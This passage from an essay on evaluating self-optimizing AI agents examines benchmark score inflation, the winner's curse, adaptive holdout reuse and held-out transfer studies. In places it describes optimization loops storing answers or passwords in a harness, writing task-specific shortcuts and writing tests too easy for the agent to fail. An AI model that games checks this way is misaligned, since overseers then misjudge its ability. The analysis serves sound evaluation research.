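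A benchmark score is weak evidence of general ability even when the system hasn't been tuned toward the benchmark. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that an average score depends on both the benchmark and the system and is not an estimate of capability. For example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. That figure doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, easy or hard, and it is a poor guide to results on other mathematics benchmarks.

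Zhou and colleagues propose a profile of abilities instead. They rate each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. They then estimate the level a system can reach on each scale. In a simplified version with four scales, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the system only reaches level 2. Such a profile supports general claims much better than an average does, but self-optimization can still distort it. If a harness stored the answers to some of the hardest reasoning questions, the system's estimated reasoning ability would rise along with its score.

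Psychologists also check claims about general abilities by comparing scores across tests. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), while scores on tests of different abilities should not be closely related (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks, using the outputs of 53 models. It also notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, so a new benchmark may agree with an older one only because both are flawed. Still, if the repair agent gained 28 points on one repair benchmark and none on a second, it would be hard to argue that it had become better at repairing software.

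Critics quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present any benchmark dataset as general purpose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a benchmark unsuitable as a broad label of capability can still be useful for detecting the effect of a meaningful change. On that view, the gain on the repair benchmark could be good evidence that the edits did something worthwhile, without being evidence that the agent is generally capable.

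### One system is better than another

Suppose the repair agent scored 50 before it began editing itself and 78 after many rounds of self-optimization, while a rival scored 70 on its first attempt. If a buyer could put the rival through the same rounds, the rival might well be the better purchase.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe the same problem in model training in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test data, which is wrongful, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. They don't regard the latter as malpractice, but it confounds comparisons, since one model may outscore another only because its developers prepared it more thoroughly.

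The best evidence on the other side comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. For years, researchers competed on the same images and adapted their methods to earlier results. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Recht and colleagues later collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested well-known models. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore supported claims about which model was better, but not claims about exact accuracy.

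Overfitting may not have caused the drop. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, but years of fitting to the same images should, if anything, have made it larger for them. Recht and colleagues attributed it to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images.

This is a good reason not to dismiss rankings just because people have used a benchmark heavily, but it may not apply to self-optimized agents. The ImageNet test had roughly 100 images in each of 1,000 classes, so a rule that got one more image right would have raised the score by about 0.001 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, a rule that gets one more task right adds 1.1 points. The rankings of self-optimizing agents also seem less stable. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simple games, and in one game the agent that led at the practiced difficulty fell behind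 when the game got harder.

### The optimizing method works

Researchers often publish a self-optimized score to show that their self-optimization method works. This is a claim about what the method would do next time, on a different benchmark or with a different model, so a complete run of the loop is only one observation, even if it involved thousands of trials. Srikanth and colleagues ran their main loop three times in full. It accepted seven improvements in one run, four in another and two in the third. Anyone who saw only the run with seven would have overestimated the method.

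The choice of tasks matters as well as the number of runs. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) calls a single score after optimization a weak signal, because an optimizer that searches long enough over a fixed set of tasks can find changes that raise the score without helping on anything else. It therefore tests optimizers in two phases and adds new tasks in the second. *GEPA*, the method that rewrites prompts after reading traces, made strong gains in the first phase, but they transferred weakly to the second or did harm there.

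A claim about a method also needs a comparison with other uses of the same money. If running the loop costs a thousand dollars and raises the score by five points, but spending that money on extra attempts with the original harness would have raised it by six, the method was not worth using.

### A dangerous ability is within reach

Some benchmarks test for abilities that developers would prefer a model not to have, such as breaking into computer networks. These scores are usually meant to support a claim about what somebody could get the model to do with reasonable effort, so an untuned score can understate the risk. Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research organization, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, therefore tune agents on purpose, which they call elicitation.

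The ARC-AGI-2 results suggest how much an evaluator could miss by testing a model alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own, but an outside company got 54% from the same model. If those puzzles had been attacks on a power grid, the lower score would have badly understated the danger. The cost would not be very reassuring either, since $31 is little to spend on a successful attack.

A careful evaluator improves the agent on one set of tasks and then measures it on a separate test set. The aim is to estimate what the model could do after any improvements others might plausibly make. The developer may release better tools for it, users may find better prompts, and a thief who stole the weights could train the model further. Evaluators may also add a safety margin for improvements they have not thought of.

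Self-optimization suits this work because a proposer can try far more versions of a harness than a small team of evaluators can. It also makes low scores more informative. If an agent fails on its first attempt, the evaluators learn very little about what the model could do with help. If it still fails after a proposer has spent a week trying to improve it, they have better reason to think the model can't do the task, although a more skillful attacker might still succeed.

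Elicitation can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose evaluators want to know whether an agent can break into servers, and let a proposer improve it on twenty practice servers. If the proposer stores each server's password in the harness, the agent will get into all twenty without being any more dangerous than before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) provides a rubric for judging studies of dangerous behavior. To earn its best rating for construct validity, a study should address alternative explanations, such as memorization and pattern matching. Testing the agent on held-out servers would expose the stored passwords, but not a benchmark-wide shortcut, such as a weak default setting that the designers had left on every server in the benchmark.

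Expert knowledge in the harness is harder to deal with. If a professional hacker writes detailed instructions for the agent, the agent's score reflects what the model can do with a professional's help. That may be the right thing to measure if such instructions are easy to find, or if the worry is about professional criminals. But the score would be misleading evidence that the model turns beginners into hackers.

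### The argument for discounting

The case for discounting self-optimized scores is mostly about claims that go beyond the tested tasks. It has three premises:

1. People read a benchmark score as evidence about how a system will do on other tasks.
2. The score is such evidence only if the tested tasks stand in for tasks to which nobody has fitted the system.
3. Self-optimization on the benchmark breaks that link.

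It would follow that people should not read a self-optimized score in the usual way.

An obvious objection to the first premise is that specialized ability has value. The company with twelve software projects doesn't care whether its agent can repair anybody else's. But it doesn't need the 100 repairs in the benchmark either, because programmers finished those long ago. It needs an agent that can fix next month's bugs. Those come from a much narrower range than software in general, but they are still different from the benchmark's tasks, and the score is useful to the company only as evidence of how well the agent will fix them.

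A specialist also has to ask whether a high-scoring system would be useful in practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss GraphCast, a machine-learning model that outperformed a leading physics-based system on several measures in a weather benchmark. Companies that plan energy supplies depend heavily on estimates of how uncertain a forecast is. GraphCast doesn't provide them, so even an excellent score would not settle whether such a company should use it. The first premise therefore holds in nearly all cases, apart from discovery problems.

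People who reject the second premise often point out that nobody discounts a medical student's grade because the student studied for the exam. But students usually practice on old papers and then take a new one. The equivalent for an agent would be to optimize on the search set and report the score on a held-out set, which is consistent with the argument. The search score is more like a grade from a student's twentieth attempt at the same paper, with the marked script returned after every attempt, and a hospital would not want to hire a doctor based on that grade.

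Examiners also know from long experience roughly what else a person who passes a given exam can do. A student who can answer questions about the heart has normally learned a lot of other medicine too. Nobody has comparable experience with agents that rewrite themselves, and such an agent might learn to answer the questions and very little else.

The words "only if" in the second premise seem too strong, though. Researchers had adapted their models to ImageNet for years, and the models' ranking still carried over to new images. So a score on tasks that shaped the system can be evidence about other tasks, and the premise is better stated as a matter of degree. But researchers had to collect new images and test the models again to learn that the ranking was reliable, because they could not have learned it from the old scores.

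Defenders of self-optimized scores can answer the third premise by pointing out that human engineers tune harnesses too. If tuning breaks the link, they can argue, it does so for nearly every entry on a public leaderboard, and singling out the machines would be arbitrary. The demand for consistency is fair, but it calls for caution about both results when an engineer and a proposer have each studied every failure on the test tasks. Readers should discount a score according to how much the test tasks shaped the harness. The discount will often be larger for an automated loop, which has more chances to fit the harness to those tasks.

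How badly self-optimization damages the link is also an open question. Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from their loop and tested it on four benchmarks that had not been used to select it. It matched or beat an agent that human engineers had developed over two years, which would be very unlikely if the link had broken completely. But the damage can be severe. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents wrote their own tests and used them to improve their work. They gained an average of 16.9 points per build on those tests but only 3.2 on the held-out tasks, partly, it seems, because the tests they wrote were too easy.

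The corrected argument supports a more modest conclusion. Self-optimization makes performance on the tested tasks a weaker guide to performance on other tasks, and the search score doesn't measure how much weaker. A reader who has only that score shouldn't rely on it for claims about other tasks, but shouldn't assume the gain is worthless either. A reader who also has results from held-out tasks can use those instead.

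### Self-improvement as the thing to measure

Someone might accept all this and still think the argument misses what is interesting about the repair agent, which is that it went from 50 repairs to 78 by rewriting itself. According to Xu and colleagues, many people see self-improving systems as a promising route to artificial general intelligence. On this view, the agent's ability to improve itself matters more than its skill at repairs, and it would be perverse to discount its score because it used that ability to get it.

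The view has some support from François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. High skill at a task is not enough, because developers can produce it by building in enough knowledge or by giving the system enough practice. Chollet therefore measures skill relative to what the system started with and what it has experienced. His full formula has several weights, but the core of it is a ratio, averaged over many tasks:

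generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the test goes beyond what the system could have learned from its practice. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and reach the same score on the same unfamiliar tasks. If one needed five practice tasks and the other five hundred, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

To apply the ratio to a self-optimized agent, we have to decide what counts as the system. The denominator grows whether we choose the finished agent, in which case everything the proposer wrote into the harness counts as prior knowledge, or the whole loop including the proposer, in which case twenty rounds of attempts count as experience. If the final test also uses the same tasks as the practice, the generalization difficulty is close to zero. Chollet's account therefore gives a good reason to care about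 self-improvement, but it also implies that the final score is a very poor measure of it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency of this kind, though it grants that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence. The case for measuring self-improvement separately doesn't depend on settling this, because the ability to improve is different from the score after improvement.

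To measure the ability to improve, testers would have to compare improvers. They could give each one the same starting harness, executor, feedback and budget on a benchmark none of them had seen, then measure the gain on held-out tasks. Xu and colleagues similarly count a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks the agent did not encounter during refinement, and as "task fitting" to the extent that it doesn't.

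They also adjust for different starting points by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

(final score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

If the reference score is 100, an agent that goes from 50 to 78 has closed 56% of the gap, and so has one that goes from 75 to 89. The ratio becomes unstable when a system starts near the reference score. In one game, an agent fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on tasks it had already seen, which gave an index value of −179%.

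Testers should also check that an agent is learning from its results, because repeated guessing will eventually improve on the first guess even without learning. *OPT-BENCH* (2026) compares each agent with a version that has no memory of its earlier attempts, and counts the tasks on which the agent with feedback does better.

The strongest claim about self-improvement is that an agent has become better at improving itself, so that each round makes the next one more productive. A rising benchmark score is poor evidence for this. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues examined 915 changes that three methods had kept. Every change altered how the agents worked on tasks rather than the procedure for making improvements, although one method allowed changes to that procedure.

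Srikanth and colleagues tested the claim directly with their "ignition test". In their system, an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent and keeps a rewrite if the inner agent does better on hidden evaluations. In the main run, a human-engineered agent did the rewriting. For the ignition test, the team took the best inner agent from the first 50 steps and had it rewrite a copy of itself. They compared it with the human-engineered agent, which rewrote the same starting code, and ran each three times for 50 steps.

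The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, which might mean it was the more efficient improver. But the results varied so much between runs that the team considered the test inconclusive, and they could not afford enough further runs to settle it. The self-improved agent had already beaten its own starting version on all four outside benchmarks.

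## How choosing the best of many versions inflates a score

The ignition test was inconclusive because its results varied so much between runs. A self-optimization loop keeps the highest-scoring version, so the same kind of variation can raise the score even if no edit helps and nobody cheats.

### Twenty equally good versions

Suppose a proposer writes 20 versions of a harness, each of which would solve 70% of all the tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. The developers run each version once on 89 tasks and publish the highest score.

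A version will solve about 62 of the 89 tasks on average, but some will do better by luck and others worse. The usual measure of this spread is the standard error. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. About two-thirds of the versions should score within 4.9 points of 70%.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. The developers can therefore expect to publish a score of about 79%, which looks like a gain of 9 points, or eight more tasks. But the winning version would still solve only 70% of new tasks.

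Using more tasks reduces the inflation considerably. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points, and the best of 20 scores is about 4 points too high. Trying fewer versions helps only somewhat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for sixteen, so on 89 tasks even the best of four scores is about 5 points too high. The best of sixty, about as many versions as the Meta-Harness system tries, is about 11 points too high.

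Lin and colleagues' ten-round experiment raised a Terminal-Bench score from 69.7% to 77.0%, with at least two attempts at each task. If all the versions had been equally good and their scores independent, choosing the best would still have produced a gain of about 5 points. The edits addressed failures that the system had diagnosed, so much of the gain may be real, but the search score alone can't rule out that most of it was luck.

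### Similar versions and real differences

The calculation assumes that the 20 scores are independent and the versions equally good. Neither is likely to be quite true.

Versions of one harness share most of their code, and the loop tests them on the same tasks. If those 89 tasks happen to be unusually easy, all 20 scores will be too high, and so will the score of the starting harness. An error that all the versions share doesn't create a false gain, because it doesn't help any of them win. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the inflation from choosing the best is roughly

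1.87 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is about 6 points instead of 9, and with 0.9 it is about 3.

Real differences between the versions also make the winner's lead more trustworthy. In the simplest version of Hu and Tang's model, where the errors are independent, the share of the lead that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the versions' true success rates and e is the standard error of a score. If both are 4.9 points, half of the lead is real. The best of 20 versions would score about 13 points above the average version and actually be about 6 points better. But if the true success rates differ by only a point or so, about 4% of the lead is real and the rest is luck.

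A loop may therefore be most misleading late in a search, when the easy improvements are gone. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own one-sentence instructions, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

A lucky score can also make the loop reject a better version. If a version with a true success rate below 75% scores 79% by luck, a later one with a true rate of 75% will usually score lower, and the loop will discard it.

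Developers can remove some of the luck from the winning version's score by running it again on the same tasks. However, the version may also happen to suit these 89 tasks better than other tasks of the same kind, and rerunning it won't remove that advantage. They need to test it on new tasks to find out whether it has one.

### What a small fresh test can settle

Suppose the developers had kept 34 of the 89 tasks out of the search. The winner's score on those tasks would be right on average, since the tasks weren't used to choose it. But the score's standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 34), or nearly 8 points.

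A version with a true success rate of 70% would score between about 55% and 85% on such a test 19 times out of 20. It could easily get 79% again without any real improvement, and a version that had improved to 79% could just as easily get 70%. Measuring a single score to within 5 points either way would take about 320 tasks.

Comparing two harnesses on the same 34 tasks is somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because both tend to fail the hardest tasks. Running each task several times also helps by averaging out luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't make the 34 tasks more representative.

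Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used to choose between versions. This removed the average bias in the loop's reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. A small held-out set can therefore reveal a grossly inflated score, but it can't show whether a gain of 5 points is real.

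Developers can get more information from a small pool of fresh tasks by splitting it repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called SIREN. Once the search is over and the developers have fixed a shortlist of versions, SIREN divides the fresh tasks in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each version gets, and scores the weighted versions on the other part. It repeats this with many different splits and averages the results. The average measures the whole procedure of choosing from the shortlist, not just the version that happened to win, so it is closer to what a researcher needs to support a claim that an optimizing method works.

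### When each edit depends on earlier scores

The proposer in the example could have written all 20 versions before the first test. In a real loop, it writes each version after seeing the earlier versions' scores. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test, and it can make the inflation much worse.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no information except scores. In the paper's simulation, a contest has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, and a secret subset of 4,000 determines the public leaderboard scores. A contestant submits many sets of random answers. Each set gets about half of the 4,000 right, but some do slightly better by luck. The contestant keeps only those sets and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The vote combines their small advantages, so the final entry scores well above 50% on the leaderboard. It still gets only about half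 of the other 8,000 questions right.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compare the two situations in general terms. If researchers choose k models without looking at the n test examples, the largest error in the scores is on the order of

√(log k / n)

If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can be as large as

√(k / n)

Going from 20 models to 2,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.6 and the second by 10.

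The safest solution is to use a fresh test every time, but that soon becomes too expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to use one hidden test set, or holdout, many times. Analysts can use a separate training set freely, but they can access the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

When an analyst asks how well a model does, Thresholdout compares the model's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If the scores are close, say within 4 points, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they are further apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It gives a fixed number of these noisy holdout answers, then stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the holdout score by asking about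 borderline cases.

With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions the analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about the square of that size. This guarantee requires the examples to be drawn independently from one population.

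Dwork and colleagues tried this on data with random labels, which no model can predict with more than 50% accuracy. When an analyst used the same ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples to select variables and then to score the resulting model, the reported accuracy was over 63%. Using Thresholdout prevented this inflation.

The method would help little with a benchmark of 89 tasks, though. The formulas in the proof require more than four million examples to answer 20 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for practical use, and 10,000 examples were enough in their simulation, but agent benchmarks are much smaller than even that.

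Blum and Hardt designed a simpler mechanism for leaderboards, the Ladder:

1. Score each new submission on the hidden examples.
2. If it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

If the Ladder's margin is 5 points and the previous best is 70%, a submission that scores 74% leaves the published best unchanged, while one that scores 76.2% is published as 75%. Contestants can't build on small lucky gains because they never see them. For k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, which grows very slowly as submissions increase. Under the random-answer attack, the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased, while those of an ordinary leaderboard quickly became unreliable. On 1,785 real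 submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced almost the same ranking.

The Ladder assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

Blum and Hardt also have a version that calculates its margin from how much the results of two submissions differ from example to example. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, a new harness that changed the outcome of a fifth of them would have to gain at least five more tasks than it lost before the leaderboard showed any progress, and most single edits would not gain that many.

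Hu and Tang tested several rules that apply a similar margin inside the loop, keeping only edits that clearly help. None reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored higher. The strictest, an ordinary significance test, reduced the real improvement on one task by 7 to 12 points because it rejected so many good edits. A loop may do better by accepting doubtful edits and using a separate test to measure the result.

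### Why reuse did little harm on Kaggle

Machine learning researchers have ignored most of this advice for decades, putting their test sets on the internet and competing on them for years. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field made progress with them even though, by the rules of statistics, they should have failed.

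The most extensive evidence comes from Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data during the competition, and a private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been noticeably lower than their public ones.

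Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The exceptions usually had very small test sets or data that was not split at random. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the usual warnings about reusing test sets, and on whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

The size of the test sets explains part of this. In half of the competitions that used plain accuracy and whose data could be checked, the public part of the test set had at least 3,000 examples. At that size, even the best score among 1,000 equally good, independent submissions would be less than 3 points too high. Only two of these competitions had fewer than 100 public examples, so Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks, would have been among the smallest. One of the exceptions had 209 public examples, more than twice as many as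 Terminal-Bench has tasks.

Contestants also tend to submit similar models. Mania and colleagues examined 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been only 62%. As with the 20 harnesses, luck adds less to the winner's score when the errors are similar.

How people use scores may also limit the inflation. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

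### Whether agents are different

Some of these explanations also apply to self-optimization. Versions of one harness around one model probably resemble each other even more than the ImageNet models did. But agent benchmarks are much smaller, and the loop gets far more feedback than a Kaggle contestant, who sees a score but not the correct answers and can submit only so often. A proposer can study full traces and write another version within minutes. This makes the search tasks more like training data, and people don't expect a score on training data to hold up on other tasks.

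Hu and Tang provide the closest test of whether the Kaggle result carries over. In their main study, a language model rewrote its own instructions over 20 rounds, producing four new versions in each, and kept whichever scored best on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

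The proposer in this study was given examples of failures only from a separate pool of questions, so it couldn't have studied the questions used to choose which version to keep. Repeated choosing was enough to inflate the score. Hu and Tang found that by the later rounds, the inflation had grown by about 7 points with 64 questions and 2 with 256 since the start of the search. A benchmark of 89 tasks falls between the two, which suggests an inflation of several points, though their experiments covered only instructions for classification and grade-school mathematics. Agents work in many steps, and their results vary more from run to run. In Hu and Tang's model, this extra noise makes the winner's curse worse if nothing else changes.

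An inflated score can still contain a large real gain. Hu and Tang ran the prompt optimizer GEPA with 16 validation questions. On one task, classifying questions by topic, the validation score rose by 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. On another, sorting bank customers' requests, it rose by 18.8 points, of which 1.2 were real. Nobody could have distinguished these two cases using only the validation scores.

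In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in agents. They had five frontier models optimize harnesses for four benchmarks. They divided one of these, Terminal-Bench, into 17 development tasks, 36 validation tasks and 36 test tasks. The models could read traces from the development tasks but saw only an average score for the validation tasks. They never saw the test tasks, which the researchers used only to score the final harness.

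Validation scores were available for 162 of the 180 runs. In 115 of these (71%), the final harness scored lower on the test than the best validation score seen during the search. The proposers may have overfitted by selecting on the validation score, or the test tasks may have been harder. Ursekar and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, so they conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic.

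The caution is justified because all the runs on a benchmark used the same division of tasks. If one benchmark happened to get a harder test set, that could have lowered the test scores of some forty runs at once. The 115 lower test scores are therefore weaker evidence of selection than they seem, even though only about half of the runs should have scored lower if the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect. Comparing the starting harness's scores on the two sets would help, because nobody chose that harness for its validation score. If it also did worse on the test tasks, they were probably harder.

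The proposers used most of their allowed task attempts, but in a few large batches. The median run used 83% of its allowance in 8 of a possible 200 evaluations. Proposers requested a full trace in only 7 of the 180 runs. These runs therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a proposer studies its failures closely and tests dozens of versions, as the Meta-Harness proposer does.

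## Whether self-made improvements carry over to unseen tasks

In other studies, proposers did read their failures closely, and the researchers tested the finished harnesses on tasks not used in the search. Some did no better than the harnesses they started from and a few did worse, but others gained more than 15 points.

### Five revisions against five attempts

A loop that revises a harness five times also gives the executor five attempts at every task, and extra attempts would help even if the harness were never revised. So besides objecting to searching and scoring on the same tasks, Wang and colleagues call for matched-budget comparisons, in which each method gets the same feedback and the same amount of computing.

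They compared four methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with the same harness, which had a single tool for running shell commands, and could spend five attempts on each task:

- In parallel sampling, the model makes five independent attempts and chooses one.
- In sequential refinement, the model reads a summary of its last attempt before it makes the next.
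- In harness evolution, a proposer revises one harness for all the tasks, using the system of Lin and colleagues.
- In harness scaling, a proposer revises a separate harness for each task.

Wang and colleagues first withheld the benchmark's test results, so the models had to judge their own work. They then repeated the experiment with those results, which let every method recognize a successful attempt. The table gives averages over the three models.

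| Method | Score without test results | With test results: tasks solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt only) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, harness evolution was the only method that did worse on average than a single attempt with the starting harness. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. Even when test results showed the proposer which tasks had failed, five rounds of revision solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the unchanged harness.

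Wang and colleagues also compare the 82.0% for parallel sampling with the 69.7% that the best evolved harnesses scored on a single attempt. This comparison is less fair, because parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of five attempts passes. A better comparison is with the starting harness on a single attempt, which the evolved harnesses beat by 2.1 points.

A matched budget also somewhat disadvantages harness evolution because it counts the whole cost of the search against these 89 tasks. A company that uses parallel sampling has to pay for five attempts at every new task. A better harness may be expensive to find but add little to the cost of each later task, so a company could recover the search cost over thousands of tasks, provided the harness is also better on tasks outside the search.

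Wang and colleagues let the proposer see test results on 45 search tasks, used 10 other tasks for validation and held out another 34. On the held-out tasks, the chosen harness raised Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. Each task was run twice, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt out of 68.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the proposer had written task-specific shortcuts. But their figures suggest that it may have found little worth transferring, since the evolved harnesses gained only about 2 points even on tasks that had guided the search. The search lasted only five rounds, half as long as the one Lin and colleagues ran, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of 5 points.

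They suggest another explanation, which is that a shell tool and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve at all. Most of the remaining failures would then come from the model, and no harness would fix them.

### Ten new tasks

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* also used held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, but compared three optimization methods. Each method had 200 task attempts to improve the same starting harness on 12 hard tasks, and GPT-5.5 both proposed the changes and ran the tasks. The researchers then added 10 hard tasks with longer time limits and tested each harness twice on all 22.

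The published transfer scores cover all 22 tasks, including the 12 that each method had practiced on. The starting harness scored 56.8%, GEPA 54.5%, Meta-Harness 68.2% and RELAI-VCL 72.7%. Subtracting the results for the 12 practiced tasks measures transfer better because it leaves only the 10 unseen ones. This assumes that the researchers used the same trials for both sets of scores, which is consistent with the one result they report separately.

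| Harness | Passes on search tasks (of 24 trials) | Passes on new tasks (of 20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

GEPA passed three fewer trials on the new tasks than the starting harness did, which could easily be chance. Its prompt is more convincing evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and the researchers found that the added text was lessons for individual search tasks. Meta-Harness instead made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished. These gained only one pass on the search tasks but four on the new ones.

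RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it could already solve. RELAI, the company that makes the method and ran the study, suggests that this rule filters out narrow shortcuts. This is plausible, since an edit that breaks nothing is less likely to be one, but Meta-Harness did about as well on the new tasks without the rule.

The rule may matter more when an agent keeps optimizing. In a second phase, each method had another 200 attempts, this time with all 22 tasks in the search, so the scores don't measure transfer to unseen tasks. RELAI-VCL rose to 77.3% and GEPA to 72.7%, while Meta-Harness fell to 59.1%.

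### A new harness for every game

Wang and colleagues had much better results with long games, where they expected the harness to matter more. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 and started from a version of VISTA, a harness other researchers had built for these games. They compared harness scaling with sequential refinement, allowing 2,000 actions for each. In sequential refinement, the agent learned from its earlier attempts but kept the same harness. In harness scaling, it could also rewrite its memory, instructions and tools while it played.

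Harness scaling raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative gain of about 80% for each. The agents wrote their own tools, including one that compares successive frames of a game and another that records how the game's states are connected. On the game TR87, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to the maximum of 100.

The second test used five games from EdgeBench, including the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator, with twelve hours for each. The average gain was 4 to 6 points, or about 11% in relative terms. The results were also less consistent, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the games when it could revise its harness.

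These are good results for self-optimization under a matched budget, since the fixed harness had the same chance to learn from feedback. But in both experiments the agent adapted its harness to the same game it was scored on. The results show that rewriting tools is a good way to master an unfamiliar game, which is much closer to learning during a test than to preparing for one. They don't show whether tools written for one game would help with the next. To measure that, the researchers would have to freeze the harness after one game and use it on another.

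Wang and colleagues say they were not looking for a harness that transfers to other tasks, and a buyer with a single long-running task wouldn't need one. But a buyer with many different tasks would have to pay to adapt the harness to each one, and should include that cost when comparing agents.

### Searching on several benchmarks at once

A proposer that sees only one benchmark gets little pressure to write changes that also work elsewhere. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore had proposers improve a single harness for five benchmarks of web search, office work and general assistance. The proposers could see 160 tasks, and the final test used 448 others from the same five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was always the executor, while nine models each served as proposer for up to 20 rounds.

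All nine improved the held-out score, from 29.7 with the starting harness to between 35.9 and 46.3 with the evolved ones. A combination of harnesses that human engineers had built for the separate kinds of work scored 47.5, slightly more than the best evolved harness.

With 448 held-out tasks, the larger gains are too big to be luck in the final test, but they came mostly from web search tasks. The best proposer, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised search scores from 11.7 to 44.5, which accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points it gained overall. The starting harness had only a shell tool and a way to submit an answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages. It raised office task scores by 3.2 points, while two of the other proposers lowered them slightly.

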